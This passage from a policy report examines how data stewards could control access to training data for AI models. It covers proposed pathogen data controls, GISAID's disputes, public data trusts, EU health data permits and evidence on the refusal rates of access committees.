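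Congress would assign an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The government would form the Board from experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the more concerning types of experiment. The proposal is less specific about who would rule on requests to use the data, though applicants would get a fast answer and could appeal to a neutral body.

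These features respond to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees of NIH employees decide who may use human genetic data. Decisions can take months, scientists have complained that some seem arbitrary, and applicants have little chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also object that the NIH funds much of the research it oversees and that many of its rules bind only institutions it funds. The Board's rules would also apply to companies. That would be a considerable change, because the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that privately funded researchers need not submit data to national repositories and are responsible for securing it themselves.

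Controls on biological data have wider support than these five BDLs do. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for their field. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), Pannu said that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, had also endorsed targeted controls. Pannu described the BDLs as a preliminary framework.

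Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan by the biosecurity group NTI | bio to control access to the AI tools instead of the data, also according to risk. A steward could use both kinds of control, since restricting access to data does not restrict the use of models that already exist.

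### GISAID's record as a gatekeeper

Scientists have shared virus data under a binding agreement since 2008, when GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, opened its database. Laboratories had reason to hesitate before publishing sequences openly, because others could use the data without crediting them. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett (2017) warn in *Data, disease and diplomacy* that timely international sharing "cannot be taken for granted", even though governments need the data to respond to an outbreak.

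GISAID controls access to its data through a contract. Users must prove who they are and sign a Database Access Agreement, which requires them to credit the laboratories that produced the data, make a reasonable attempt to collaborate with them, and not pass the data to anyone who has not signed. Knowledge's encyclopedia entry *GISAID* describes the agreement's terms as "weighted in favour of the data provider".

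*Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reports that by March 2021 GISAID held more than 700,000 genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19, from more than 160 countries. This was by far the largest such collection. The contract probably helped persuade some laboratories to contribute, though the urgency of the pandemic must have helped too. GISAID therefore provides good evidence that registration and a contract are compatible with fast, worldwide sharing, but little evidence about preventing misuse, because the agreement mainly protects the contributors' interests and does not sort data by danger.

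GISAID's record on controlling access is much worse. In 2009 the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which had built the database, disconnected it from GISAID's website in a contract dispute that ended up in court, according to EncycloReader. In a 2023 investigation by the journal *Science*, reproduced in Awesome Capital's *control issues* (2023), several virologists said their data feeds had stopped without explanation after they made even mild criticisms. The virologist Marion Koopmans described several calls from GISAID's founder, Peter Bogner, "with a rather intimidating tone".

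In March 2023, GISAID suspended a group of scientists who had analysed sequences from the Wuhan market at the centre of the debate over the pandemic's origin. GISAID (2023) told them by email that it was investigating complaints that they had broken the access agreement. It restored their access a day after the suspension as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025).

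A longer dispute began over automatic data feeds. Nextstrain, a project that tracks how viruses evolve, had used a GISAID feed since January 2020. In November 2025, Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) reported the loss of that feed. GISAID had also hosted the matching data files, because its agreement did not allow Nextstrain to reshare them. In January 2026, GISAID (2026) terminated another user's feed agreement, which dated from March 2020.

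GISAID says it was enforcing its terms. In *Individual Two redacted correspondence* (2026), it complains that the website Outbreak.info had downloaded data for 37 days without updating its public pages, although the feed was solely for that site. In *Individual Four redacted correspondence* (2026), it accuses another user of republishing data for purposes GISAID had not approved. Its *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) attributes the criticism to a small but vocal group and says GISAID treats all users equally. Nextstrain's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026), written with members of three other projects, disputes this account and accuses GISAID of rewriting history.

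Some of GISAID's complaints may be justified, since a steward has to be able to cut off users who break their agreements. But according to its *Data-related complaints, 28 September 2025* (2025), GISAID investigates the alleged breaches itself, and its own governing bodies help review the findings. Users who lose access have no obvious independent body to turn to, and outsiders can't easily tell enforcement from retaliation. The Pathogen Data Board's published rules, deadlines and outside appeals would deal with much of this problem. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* treats GISAID's governance as an issue for the international pandemic agreement as well.

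### Objections to controlling pathogen data

Critics can reasonably say that controls come too late, because so much viral data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this for existing data, which their rules would not cover. Their case depends on future measurements being more revealing than what is online today. Pannu's example is comprehensive maps of how genetic changes in a pandemic virus alter its behaviour. Once such a map is public, nobody can recall it. Maiwald and colleagues provide some experimental support for this reply. They found that withholding one viral family's data mainly weakened a model on that family, so data on one virus may be a poor substitute for data on another. But controls on new data can't make future models less capable than today's public data already allows.

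Restrictions might also slow work on vaccines. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the BDLs to early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome openly on January 10, and the vaccine makers Moderna and BioNTech were using viral data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Laboratory studies of how the virus entered human cells might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

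The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a significant outbreak. In January 2020, however, nobody knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread, and an expert panel would have had to decide before it had good evidence. The genome would probably have counted as BDL-1, so scientists could have obtained it after registering, but the functional studies would have been harder to get. A standing rule that opened data on any new human virus for a fixed period would avoid the wait for a panel. It would also release some of the most sensitive data just as scientists were producing it, so the Board would have to decide in advance whether to favor speed or control.

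Other countries could sequence the same viruses and publish the results. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their plan can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect governments to cooperate because none benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. There is some reason for hope in GISAID, a database that laboratories in more than 160 countries used under common terms. But those terms gave contributors credit and continuing control of their data, whereas the BDLs would mostly give them extra work. The proposal also includes subsidised computing and better-organised data, which might make joining more attractive. Functional experiments are harder to repeat abroad than sequencing, so controls on the resulting data might last longer.

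Checking users' credentials also has limits. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses, and that Anthropic found it difficult to determine intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the people involved were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm. A steward that checked only qualifications would probably approve many such applicants, so it would also need to examine the project. This is why the BDLs require approval of each use at level 3.

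### What governments had adopted by late 2026

No government appears to have adopted the BDLs or a comparable licence for training on pathogen data. The United States had no broad federal law on AI in biology when the Congressional Research Service updated its review on November 16, 2026. The White House had issued two related policies, but neither controls training data:

- The July policy on high-risk research covers plans to make certain dangerous agents, including ones that someone designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model, unless an entity of concern takes part.
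- The November policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. It therefore applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, after any training is over.

The Web of Biological Data Act, a congressional bill, would have the Department of Energy build a single point of access to high-quality biological data, according to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). Clarksville Now's *Van Epps, Auchincloss and Young launch effort to create biological data resource* says that the department would have to include access controls suited to the sensitivity of each dataset. The bill mainly aims to give researchers more data, so these controls would be one part of a much larger resource. AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction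 in the Senate on June 11.

European rules focus on the finished model. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The lab is meant to use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

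Developers therefore still largely decide which viral data to leave out. Pannu told Axios in February that they had no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, and that some were making their best guess.

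## Choosing the steward's legal form and its power to refuse

A steward of scarce data has leverage, but its legal form determines whether it may use that leverage and for whose benefit. GISAID could cut off a user because its contract let it judge breaches itself. A European health agency will have to approve any application that meets the legal criteria, even if its staff distrust the applicant. A steward that answers only to its members might sell their data to a frontier developer for a good price.

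Besides committees and trusts, there are three other forms to consider. A data cooperative belongs to the people who supply its data. Under the EU's Data Governance Act, a data intermediary brokers exchanges between data holders and users. Health data access bodies are public agencies that will issue permits under another EU law, the European Health Data Space.

| Form | Source of its power | Whom it must serve | What it may refuse | Who can overrule it |
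| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access committee | Possession of the data, plus contracts | The organisation that holds the data | Almost any request, within that organisation's policy | The organisation's board, sometimes a court |
| Private data trust | Rights that members give to trustees | Its members | Uses that conflict with members' interests | A court, if a member sues |
| Public data trust (proposed) | A statute, or developers' promises | The public | Licences for commercial training | The legislature and the courts |
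| Data cooperative | Its members' agreement | Its members | Whatever the members decide to refuse | The members |
| Data intermediary | Agreements with both sides, under EU rules | Both sides, as a neutral broker | Very little by itself | The data holder |
| Health data access body | An EU regulation | The public interest | Only applications that fail the legal criteria | The courts |

### A public trust for training data

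Chan and colleagues designed their national trust mainly to correct an economic imbalance. Developers train models on the work of writers, artists and programmers and keep most of the profit, while others bear the costs. For example, someone who gets a programming answer from a chatbot doesn't need to visit Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site that earns money from advertising.

A board of trustees would manage the data on the public's behalf. Chan and colleagues want the trust to be national, in a country with a lot of AI development such as the United States or Britain, so that it has the authority to do its work. They also want the board to represent many parts of society and report regularly to the legislature. They leave the rest of the governance to whoever sets up the trust, so the proposal does not settle who would hear a developer's appeal.

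It also doesn't settle what trustees should do when members of the public want different things. An illustrator may want the highest possible royalty, while a patient may want a cheap medical assistant as soon as possible. A duty of loyalty to both would be hard to enforce, because the trustees could defend almost any decision as loyal to someone.

The trust would control the web data that developers use for pretraining, as well as human feedback, which includes example answers that people write and their rankings of a model's output. Its restrictions would apply mainly to commercial developers of general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues would leave fields such as health care to specialised trusts.

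A developer would pay a royalty on its model's revenue in return for a licence. The trust might put the money into a fund for artists, much as Canada redistributes a levy on cassettes and CDs. Payments could begin immediately and would rise as models took over more paid work.

The trust could also require a developer to offer its model only through an online service that limits how fast each customer can use it, which would make it harder to flood the web with poor text. Regular audits could check the model's filters and the quality of its output. These terms are conditions in the full sense because the developer would have to keep to them after training. However, they mainly protect the quality of information online and do little about dangerous capabilities.

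To build a collection that could rival the developers' own, the trust might start from Common Crawl and work with an experienced group such as EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. The trust's staff would document the data and check it for errors, personal information and deliberately planted examples. They would also keep material that poses safety risks separate, supervised by a diverse panel of experts. The trustees could then license the main collection but refuse the hazardous part, which would give the trust some influence over what a model can do.

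Private emails and search histories are harder to get because outsiders cannot crawl them. Many people would ignore the option to transfer such data if companies offered it, and a government could probably require the transfer only for its own citizens. The businesses that hire people to rate models' answers might also, for competitive reasons, resist sharing those ratings, so the trust might need a legal mandate to get them too.

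The trust's power to block a training run depends on the law behind it. If joining were voluntary, a developer would join only when the benefits outweighed the royalty. Chan and colleagues propose a consumer label similar to Fair Trade and expect some developers to welcome well-documented data that carries less legal risk. The label would work only if customers noticed it, cared about it and spent enough to cover the developer's extra costs. A 1% royalty on $10 billion of annual revenue would cost $100 million a year, and a company with its own crawler would have little reason to pay that for pages it could copy itself.

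Chan and colleagues' stronger option is a regulation that forbids commercial training on web data without the trust's authorisation. This would give the trustees a real veto, because any run they refused would be unlawful. However, in the proposal, the trust checks for authorisation when a developer releases a model. By then the run is over, and the developer may already be using the model internally. To prevent an unauthorised run, the law would also have to make developers show their permission before training starts.

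Chan and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Creating such a powerful trust would take considerable political will, and gathering the data and verifying how developers used it would be expensive. The trust would also have to hand over copies of the data, because developers cannot feasibly train a large model through someone else's interface. If a copy leaked, hidden marks in the data might help the trust find the culprit, but it could then only take disciplinary action. A company might also pass scraped data to a non-profit and pay it to train the model. Chan and colleagues expect checks on the deployed model to catch this, but accept that small teams would be difficult to control.

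They also worry about capture. Developers might lobby the government or corrupt trustees, and a government might press the trust to approve a model for its intelligence services or to remove inconvenient facts from the data. Funding the trust partly from royalties would make it less dependent on the government, but part of its income would then depend on approving training.

### What trials of data trusts showed

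Britain's three pilots, which ran in 2019, were much more modest than this proposal. The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, spent a few months exploring how the organisations involved could share data. It found interest in independent stewardship, but its legal advisers did not think trust law was a suitable basis. English law does not generally treat data as property, so it is unclear what the trustees would hold. The institute therefore used "data trust" loosely, for legal structures that could include companies and contracts.

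Lawrence proposes placing people's rights over their data in a trust, rather than the data itself. This might solve the property problem, but the pilots ended at the design stage, so they neither tested the idea nor showed how trustees would treat a powerful applicant they wanted to refuse.

Sidewalk Toronto came closer to such a confrontation. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a waterfront district full of sensors. In 2018 it proposed that an independent trust control the data collected in the district's public spaces, including data collected by Sidewalk Labs itself. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser that October after learning that other companies would not have to remove people's identities from data when they collected it. In its 2019 master plan, the company called the body the Urban Data Trust and acknowledged that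 it would not legally be a trust.

Critics objected that a private company was designing its own regulator. In October 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed with Waterfront Toronto, the public agency responsible for the site, to drop the trust and rely on existing law and public oversight. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. The Urban Data Trust therefore never ruled on an application. Its main weakness was probably a lack of legitimacy, since residents had little reason to rely on a steward whose powers came from the company it was meant to check.

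### Committees and cooperatives

An access committee is easier to set up than a public trust because it needs no new law. Within the limits of participants' consent and the organisation's purposes, the committee can refuse access for reasons a statute might not list, such as doubts about a company's honesty. It can also set conditions for a new technology without waiting for a legislature.

This freedom has drawbacks. An applicant may have no independent body to appeal to, as GISAID's users found, and the organisation's board can overrule the committee if it wants a deal with a developer. A contract also binds only the people who sign it. Someone who bought UK Biobank data on Xianyu would have had no contract with UK Biobank, so the charity would have needed to rely on other law, perhaps in another country. A committee can end a user's access or ask its organisation to sue, but it cannot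 impose fines.

In a data cooperative, members typically have one vote each, regardless of how much data they supply. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, lets each account holder choose which studies may use their records. This gives the cooperative little bargaining power, because a developer can recruit the members who agree even if most refuse. To block a training run, members would have to accept a majority decision and promise not to supply the same data elsewhere. In Europe that promise would be hard to enforce, because privacy law gives people a right to obtain much of their data and pass it on.

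Cooperatives are probably better suited to people who do valuable work together than to people who happen to appear in the same database. Specialist doctors who write and grade medical tasks could turn down a contract together, and they would understand why the developer wanted the tasks. But nothing in the cooperative's legal form would make them weigh the model's danger to other people against a high fee.

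### Intermediaries under the Data Governance Act

The EU tried to create a market for neutral stewards with the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. An intermediary must notify a national authority, operate through a separate legal entity, and not use the data for its own purposes. The Act also covers data altruism organisations, which are non-profits through which people and companies voluntarily share data in the public interest.

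Few companies have become intermediaries. The European Commission had expected 100 to 150, but there were 27 registered, according to its staff analysis for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The analysis attributes this partly to governments being slow to set up the authorities. The Commission opened proceedings against 18 member states in May 2024, and six still had not notified it of an authority by November 2025.

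The intermediaries also struggled to make money under the rules, which limit how they can enrich data or analyse it across sectors. Half of the respondents at a meeting of the EU's expert board on data called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome.

The Commission has therefore proposed making the scheme voluntary and dropping the requirement for a separate entity. Its staff estimate that the entity costs about €40,000 a year, roughly a sixth of an intermediary's typical fixed costs. They concede that the changes could reduce oversight and users' trust, but expect little effect while the market is so small. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, sees the lighter rules as part of a wider shift of control to companies that hold data.

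These changes were still under negotiation in late October 2026. The European Parliament's draft report contained new rules on intermediation (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Member states agreed their own position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A 2026 Council text repeats the complaint that the current rules are too strict for intermediaries. The next step was a trilogue, a negotiation between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

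Even under the original rules, an intermediary would be a weak check on training. The data holder decides whether to share, and the Act requires the intermediary to offer its service on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The intermediary would therefore struggle to turn away a frontier developer that the holder wanted to supply.

### Permits under the European Health Data Space

Health data access bodies will have much more formal power. The EU regulation that creates them requires hospitals, registries, biobanks and most other holders of electronic health data to make it available for approved purposes beyond patients' own care. Individual researchers and the smallest businesses are generally exempt. Applicants submit their requests to an access body, a public agency that decides whether to issue a permit.

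An application must name the people who would have access, explain the intended use and its expected benefit, and describe the computing resources needed. The access body then checks that the regulation allows the purpose, that the data are necessary and proportionate, and that the applicant is qualified and can prevent misuse.

The permitted purposes include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", among them AI systems, but only in scientific research related to health or care. That research must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. It must also contribute to public health or the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or medical devices.

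| Step | Normal limit | Possible extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 3 months |
| The data holder delivers the data to the access body | 3 months | 3 months |
| The access body gives the user access | 2 months | Longer if the body specifies |

A normal case could therefore take up to eight months, and one with both three-month extensions could take up to 14. The regulation does not grant permission automatically if a body misses its deadline. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be renewed once. Users must work in a secure data environment and may download only non-personal data.

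If a user breaks the rules, the access body can revoke the permit, stop the processing and exclude the user for up to five years. Serious breaches, such as using the data for a prohibited purpose or extracting personal data, carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €800 million. Access bodies will also tell each other about enforcement measures through a shared tool. The Commission published draft specifications for the tool on September 1, 2026, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law.

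The access bodies have no track record under the regulation yet, since governments have until March 26, 2027, to name them. Applications for most data will open on March 26, 2029, and those for categories such as genetic and clinical trial data will open two years later, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), from the Commission's health department, DG SANTE.

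The regulation gives a public agency the power to refuse and takes that power away from data holders. A hospital that withholds data to obstruct their use will face daily fines. So if four hospital networks held the only records of a disease, they could not lawfully join together to refuse a developer with a permit. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits already issued. National governments may add stricter safeguards for genetic, biobank and some other sensitive data.

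The regulation may also conflict with controls on pathogen data. It requires holders to share data on pathogens that affect human health, and to provide unrestricted access to non-personal health data through open databases. Read literally, these requirements could oblige European laboratories to publish some of the measurements that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict.

### Whether a duty to grant permits leaves a veto

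An access body must refuse an application that fails any requirement. If the application meets them all and the security risks are sufficiently mitigated, the body must issue a permit. It cannot refuse just because its staff think that AI development is moving too fast. Consider how it might treat three applications:

- A company wants to train a model to find tumours in scans. This is health research that involves training an algorithm, so the body must approve it if the safeguards are adequate.
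- A frontier developer wants millions of hospital discharge letters to improve its general chatbot. It would struggle to show that this is health research or that it needs so many letters, so the body would probably have to refuse.
- The same developer wants the letters to fine-tune its newest general-purpose model as a clinical assistant. This purpose probably qualifies, even if the model also has dangerous capabilities unrelated to medicine.

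The access body would have two possible grounds for refusing the clinical assistant. It must consider risks to national defence, security and public order. The regulation also prohibits using the data to develop products or services that may harm individuals, public health or "society at large". Its examples include weaponry, illicit drugs and tobacco, which are more directly harmful than a general-purpose model. The body could argue that a model that could help design weapons belongs in the same category, but it would have to justify this in writing and perhaps defend it in court. Permits are not due to start until 2029, so no court has decided how far either ground extends.

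An access body therefore has a veto over its data, but only on grounds set by the legislature. A contract-based committee has more freedom to refuse. However, the access body's decisions may be harder to change through private pressure, because it must publish its permits, its refusals and its reasons for refusing.

Even a justified refusal may not stop a training run. When a developer requests data from several countries, each country's body decides about its own data. A Swedish body could refuse while a Spanish one approved, and the developer might be able to train on the Spanish records alone.

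The rules on foreign applicants could be a greater obstacle for American and Chinese developers. A company established outside the EU can apply only if its country has joined the scheme, which will be possible from 2035, or if the Commission has decided that the country gives EU applicants comparable access. A developer could presumably avoid this by applying through a European subsidiary.

Much will depend on how access bodies interpret broad terms. The European Patients' Forum's *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) warns that the regulation does not define "public interest", so national interpretations may diverge. The regulation reserves that purpose for public bodies and those working for them, so it should rarely decide a commercial developer's application. But the tests that apply to companies are also open to interpretation. A German patient organisation told the forum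 that Germany's access body accepts applicants who demonstrate a scientific interest, and raised concerns about how the body assesses that interest.

The forum also fears that pressure to issue permits faster will weaken ethical and scientific review, and expects small countries to find the workload especially hard. It wants patient advisory boards inside the access bodies, with paid members and a mandatory role in setting public-interest criteria. In France, patient representatives already sit on the committee that examines requests for national health data. Such boards could help an access body decide what patients would accept, but they would need technical advice to judge what a frontier model might be able to do.

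### Matching the form to the data

A public trust suits ordinary web text, but only if the law requires commercial developers to get the trust's permission to train. Without such a law, the trust would mainly be a supplier of well-documented data. Similarly, no outside steward can withhold the private data that large technology companies have about their users unless a government requires the companies to hand over control of it.

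Experts who create tasks for models could use a cooperative or a trade union, because they can refuse to do new work even if a developer keeps the old tasks. A contract-based committee suits a single research collection with no close substitute, as long as the records stay inside a secure data environment. Applicants should be able to appeal to someone outside the organisation.

National health records need a statutory agency as their steward, because one hospital's refusal achieves little and a contract cannot bind people who never signed it. The European access bodies could become a stronger check if the EU let them refuse access based on the finished model's likely capabilities, including those unrelated to health. They would then need people who could assess those capabilities, or an AI regulator to do it for them.

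A statutory body with wider discretion should control access to dangerous pathogen data. A duty to approve every compliant application would be risky, because a qualified scientist with a legitimate project could still produce a model that makes it easier to design a dangerous virus. The Pathogen Data Board proposed for the United States would have that discretion only if Congress lets it refuse a project because of what the trained model might do.

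## Reviewing an application to train a model

A steward's legal form determines what it may refuse, but someone still has to read each application and decide. Two American bodies have published unusually detailed accounts of how they do this for health data. The NIH shares genetic and health data from research through the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Its committees handle about 4,430 dbGaP requests a year, according to NIH's *Supporting Statement A* (2026). The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project controls clinical trial data, mostly from the drug and device company Johnson & Johnson.

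### What the committees check

Review starts with the applicant's identity and credentials. Under NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, an applicant must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor or senior researcher. Students and postdoctoral fellows can work on a project but can't apply for access. An official who can legally bind the institution must sign the request before the committee sees it.

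YODA's reviewers do not see the applicant's name or source of funding (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018, *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*). This makes favouritism harder. If the applicant were a frontier AI developer, it would also prevent reviewers from considering the company's past conduct, which would be important.

The committee then checks whether the project fits what participants agreed to. Each dbGaP dataset has a label that limits its use, for example to research on one disease or to non-profit research. A committee should refuse a heart disease project that asks for data labelled for diabetes research only. Some datasets also require a letter of approval from an ethics committee at the applicant's institution.

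YODA pays more attention to scientific purpose. Its reviewers ask whether the proposal has a clear aim, whether the results would add to general scientific or medical knowledge, and whether the requested data could answer the question. They do not examine the methods in technical detail. The company that ran the trials checks whether the data are available and whether it has already done a similar analysis, but YODA makes the final decision.

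dbGaP applicants name a senior IT official and promise to follow the NIH's rules for protecting the data. A committee can rarely verify such a promise itself. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015) point out in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices* that committees may lack the expertise to judge security systems at distant institutions. YODA depends less on promises because it normally keeps Johnson & Johnson's data in a secure environment.

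Research can also harm a group without identifying anyone in it, for instance by linking an ethnic minority to a stigmatised illness. NIH committees may ask an applicant for more information if they see such a risk.

Finally, the committee approves the request, rejects it or returns it for revision. dbGaP approval lasts one year, and the researcher must report on the project to renew it. A rejected applicant is told why and can resubmit. Shabani and colleagues argue that applicants also need somewhere to take complaints about a committee's decisions.

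Letting applicants appeal does not help a patient who thinks the committee was too lenient. The NIH's All of Us research programme partly addresses this problem. Anyone, including a participant, can ask its Resource Access Board to review a project, according to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*.

### How committees work in practice

The best recent evidence is a 2022 survey of 35 members of genomic access committees, reported in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024). About a third worked in North America and another third in Europe. The researchers recruited partly from their own working group on review standards, so the respondents were probably more interested in good procedure than most committee members. The sample is also small, so each answer shifts a result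 by about three percentage points.

Their committees were fairly quick:

| Average time to review a request | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Less than a week | 36% |
| One week | 6% |
| Two to three weeks | 30% |
| Four to five weeks | 21% |
| More than six weeks | 6% |

The most common cause of delay was an incomplete application, which 71% of respondents mentioned, followed by checking the researcher's identity (34%). Committee members also interpreted the terms of use differently, according to 29% of respondents. This is more worrying because similar applicants might get different answers.

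Committees also differ in how they decide. In the survey, 41% required unanimity, 41% used a majority vote, and most of the rest left the decision to the chair. One member with doubts about a frontier developer could therefore block its application at one institution and be outvoted at another.

Committee service was not part of the job description for 71% of respondents, and half said that requests for their data had increased over time. More than a third rarely or never looked at the original consent form when they assessed a request. They presumably relied on a summary or label, which saves time but can be wrong. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists three cases in which someone swapped the labels of two datasets.

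Shabani and colleagues looked up 212 committees in the European Genome-phenome Archive, a large store of genetic data. For most of them, the archive's website listed only a contact person, so an outsider could not find out who sat on the committee or how it made decisions. Access policies often did not define a qualified researcher or an acceptable project.

The division of work between access committees and ethics committees was also unclear. Access committees often left ethical questions to the ethics committee at the applicant's institution, although some looked further when a project worried them. Practice may have improved since 2015, as 82% of respondents to Lawson and colleagues' survey said their committee had written procedures.

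### Approvals, refusals and breaches

Several other bodies publish their decisions. Vivli, a non-profit platform for clinical trial data, lets the organisation that supplied the data refuse a request. Its caseload grew from about 621 requests by November 2022 (Clinical Research News, *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research*, 2022) to 2,233 by October 2026. Drug companies and research funders also share trial data through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, which has an independent review panel and reports its results in *Metrics*.

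*The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* covers requests for data from British dementia studies, and *Data sharing in clinical trials* covers two large American cancer screening trials. An NIH overview from before July 2018 gives the number of requests and approvals for dbGaP, but not the number of refusals.

| Body and period | Requests | Approved | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YODA, Johnson & Johnson trials, to August 2018 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 0 |
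| Cancer screening trials, 2012 to 2016 | 455 | 413 (91%) | At most 42 |
| dbGaP, from 2007 to before July 2018 | 30,374 | 20,272 (67%) | Not given |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, 2013 to 2024 | 757 | 484 (64%) | 91, including some told to resubmit |
| Vivli, to October 2026 | 2,233 | 1,054 (47%) | 281 |
| Dementias Platform UK, 2017 to 2019 | 377 | 171 (45%) | 80 |

These rates can't be used to rank the bodies by strictness, because the bodies start counting at different points. The dementia figures, for example, leave out 40 of the 160 project proposals, which were too vague to send to a committee. Many requests also end without a decision. Researchers withdrew 865 requests to Vivli, more than three times as many as the data suppliers refused.

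The reasons for refusal are mostly practical. In the dementia programme, 49 of the 80 refusals were for data that did not exist or did not suit the analysis. For the cancer trials, projects were refused mainly because the available data could not meet their aims. Vivli's data suppliers often cite the scope of their sharing policies, or legal and consent restrictions. They have also refused requests that competed with their own publication plans.

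As of April 2026, Vivli listed only one project that a supplier had refused as contrary to patients' interests. The supplier, Sanofi, sells enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, and the project would have evaluated whether such therapies were effective and worth their cost. Sanofi may have had good reasons to refuse, but the case illustrates how a broad public-interest test can protect the organisation that applies it.

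Recorded violations are rare. By July 2018 the NIH had approved 42,292 dbGaP requests and identified 38 violations, about one for every 1,100 approvals, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. In at least seven, approved users did research outside the purpose the committee had agreed to. Many of the others involved mistakes by the NIH or by the scientists who submitted the data. In one case, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data.

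The true number is probably higher, because the NIH relies partly on users and their institutions to report their own breaches. A researcher who used downloaded data for a second project without telling anyone might never appear in the figures.

### What a low refusal rate can show

YODA refused none of 100 requests, which could mean that its reviewers approve whatever they receive. It could also mean that the application process discourages people with poor projects, or that the staff help applicants fix problems before the final decision.

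There is good evidence that proposals are corrected before a decision is made. YODA asked for revisions to 36 of the 100 proposals, and researchers never returned two of those. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) reports that YODA's staff help researchers clarify and strengthen their proposals. An early study of three trial-data platforms, including YODA, found that panels rejected only 6.8% of the proposals that reached them, according to Applied Clinical Trials. But only 177 of the 234 submitted proposals had been processed and met the initial requirements.

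Some filtering happens before researchers apply. Researchers asked YODA about 207 trials that were not on its public list, and it could not make 83 of them available. A researcher who gives up at that point is not counted as a refused applicant.

Deterrence is harder to measure because people who decide not to apply leave no record. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (Simpson, Goldenberg et al., 2014) reports a 2010 survey of genetic researchers. Of the 80 who had obtained dbGaP data, 25 agreed that applying was easy and 39 disagreed. *The need to redefine genomic data sharing* (van Schaik, Kovalevskaya et al., 2014) reports a survey of 65 people, of whom 49% used public genetic datasets at least weekly and only 8% used restricted ones that often. Some of the researchers interviewed for that paper chose questions they could answer with data they already had.

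Applying is therefore enough trouble to put people off, but these surveys do not suggest that it mainly puts off people with bad projects. It may mainly put off people with good ones. A doctoral student with a good idea might give up after three months of paperwork, whereas a frontier developer can assign the forms to its legal department.

The rubber-stamp explanation also has some support. The NIH's list of violations includes two requests that committees approved by mistake and two more in which they missed a required check. Four errors is a tiny share of 42,292 approvals, but the list includes only errors that somebody noticed.

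If data stewards are to act as a check on frontier training, their reasons for refusing applications matter more than how often they refuse. The published figures include many cases of committees and companies turning down requests that did not fit the data or the rules, but almost none of a committee refusing a lawful, feasible and well-written project because of what its results might make possible.

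### Why the quality of review is hard to measure

Lawson and colleagues call access committees "vastly understudied". They argue that committees' procedures vary too much for anyone to evaluate their decisions properly, and that data on their internal work are scarce. Speed is much easier to measure, as are the numbers of approvals and publications that platforms such as Vivli report, but a committee could do well on all of these while making poor decisions.

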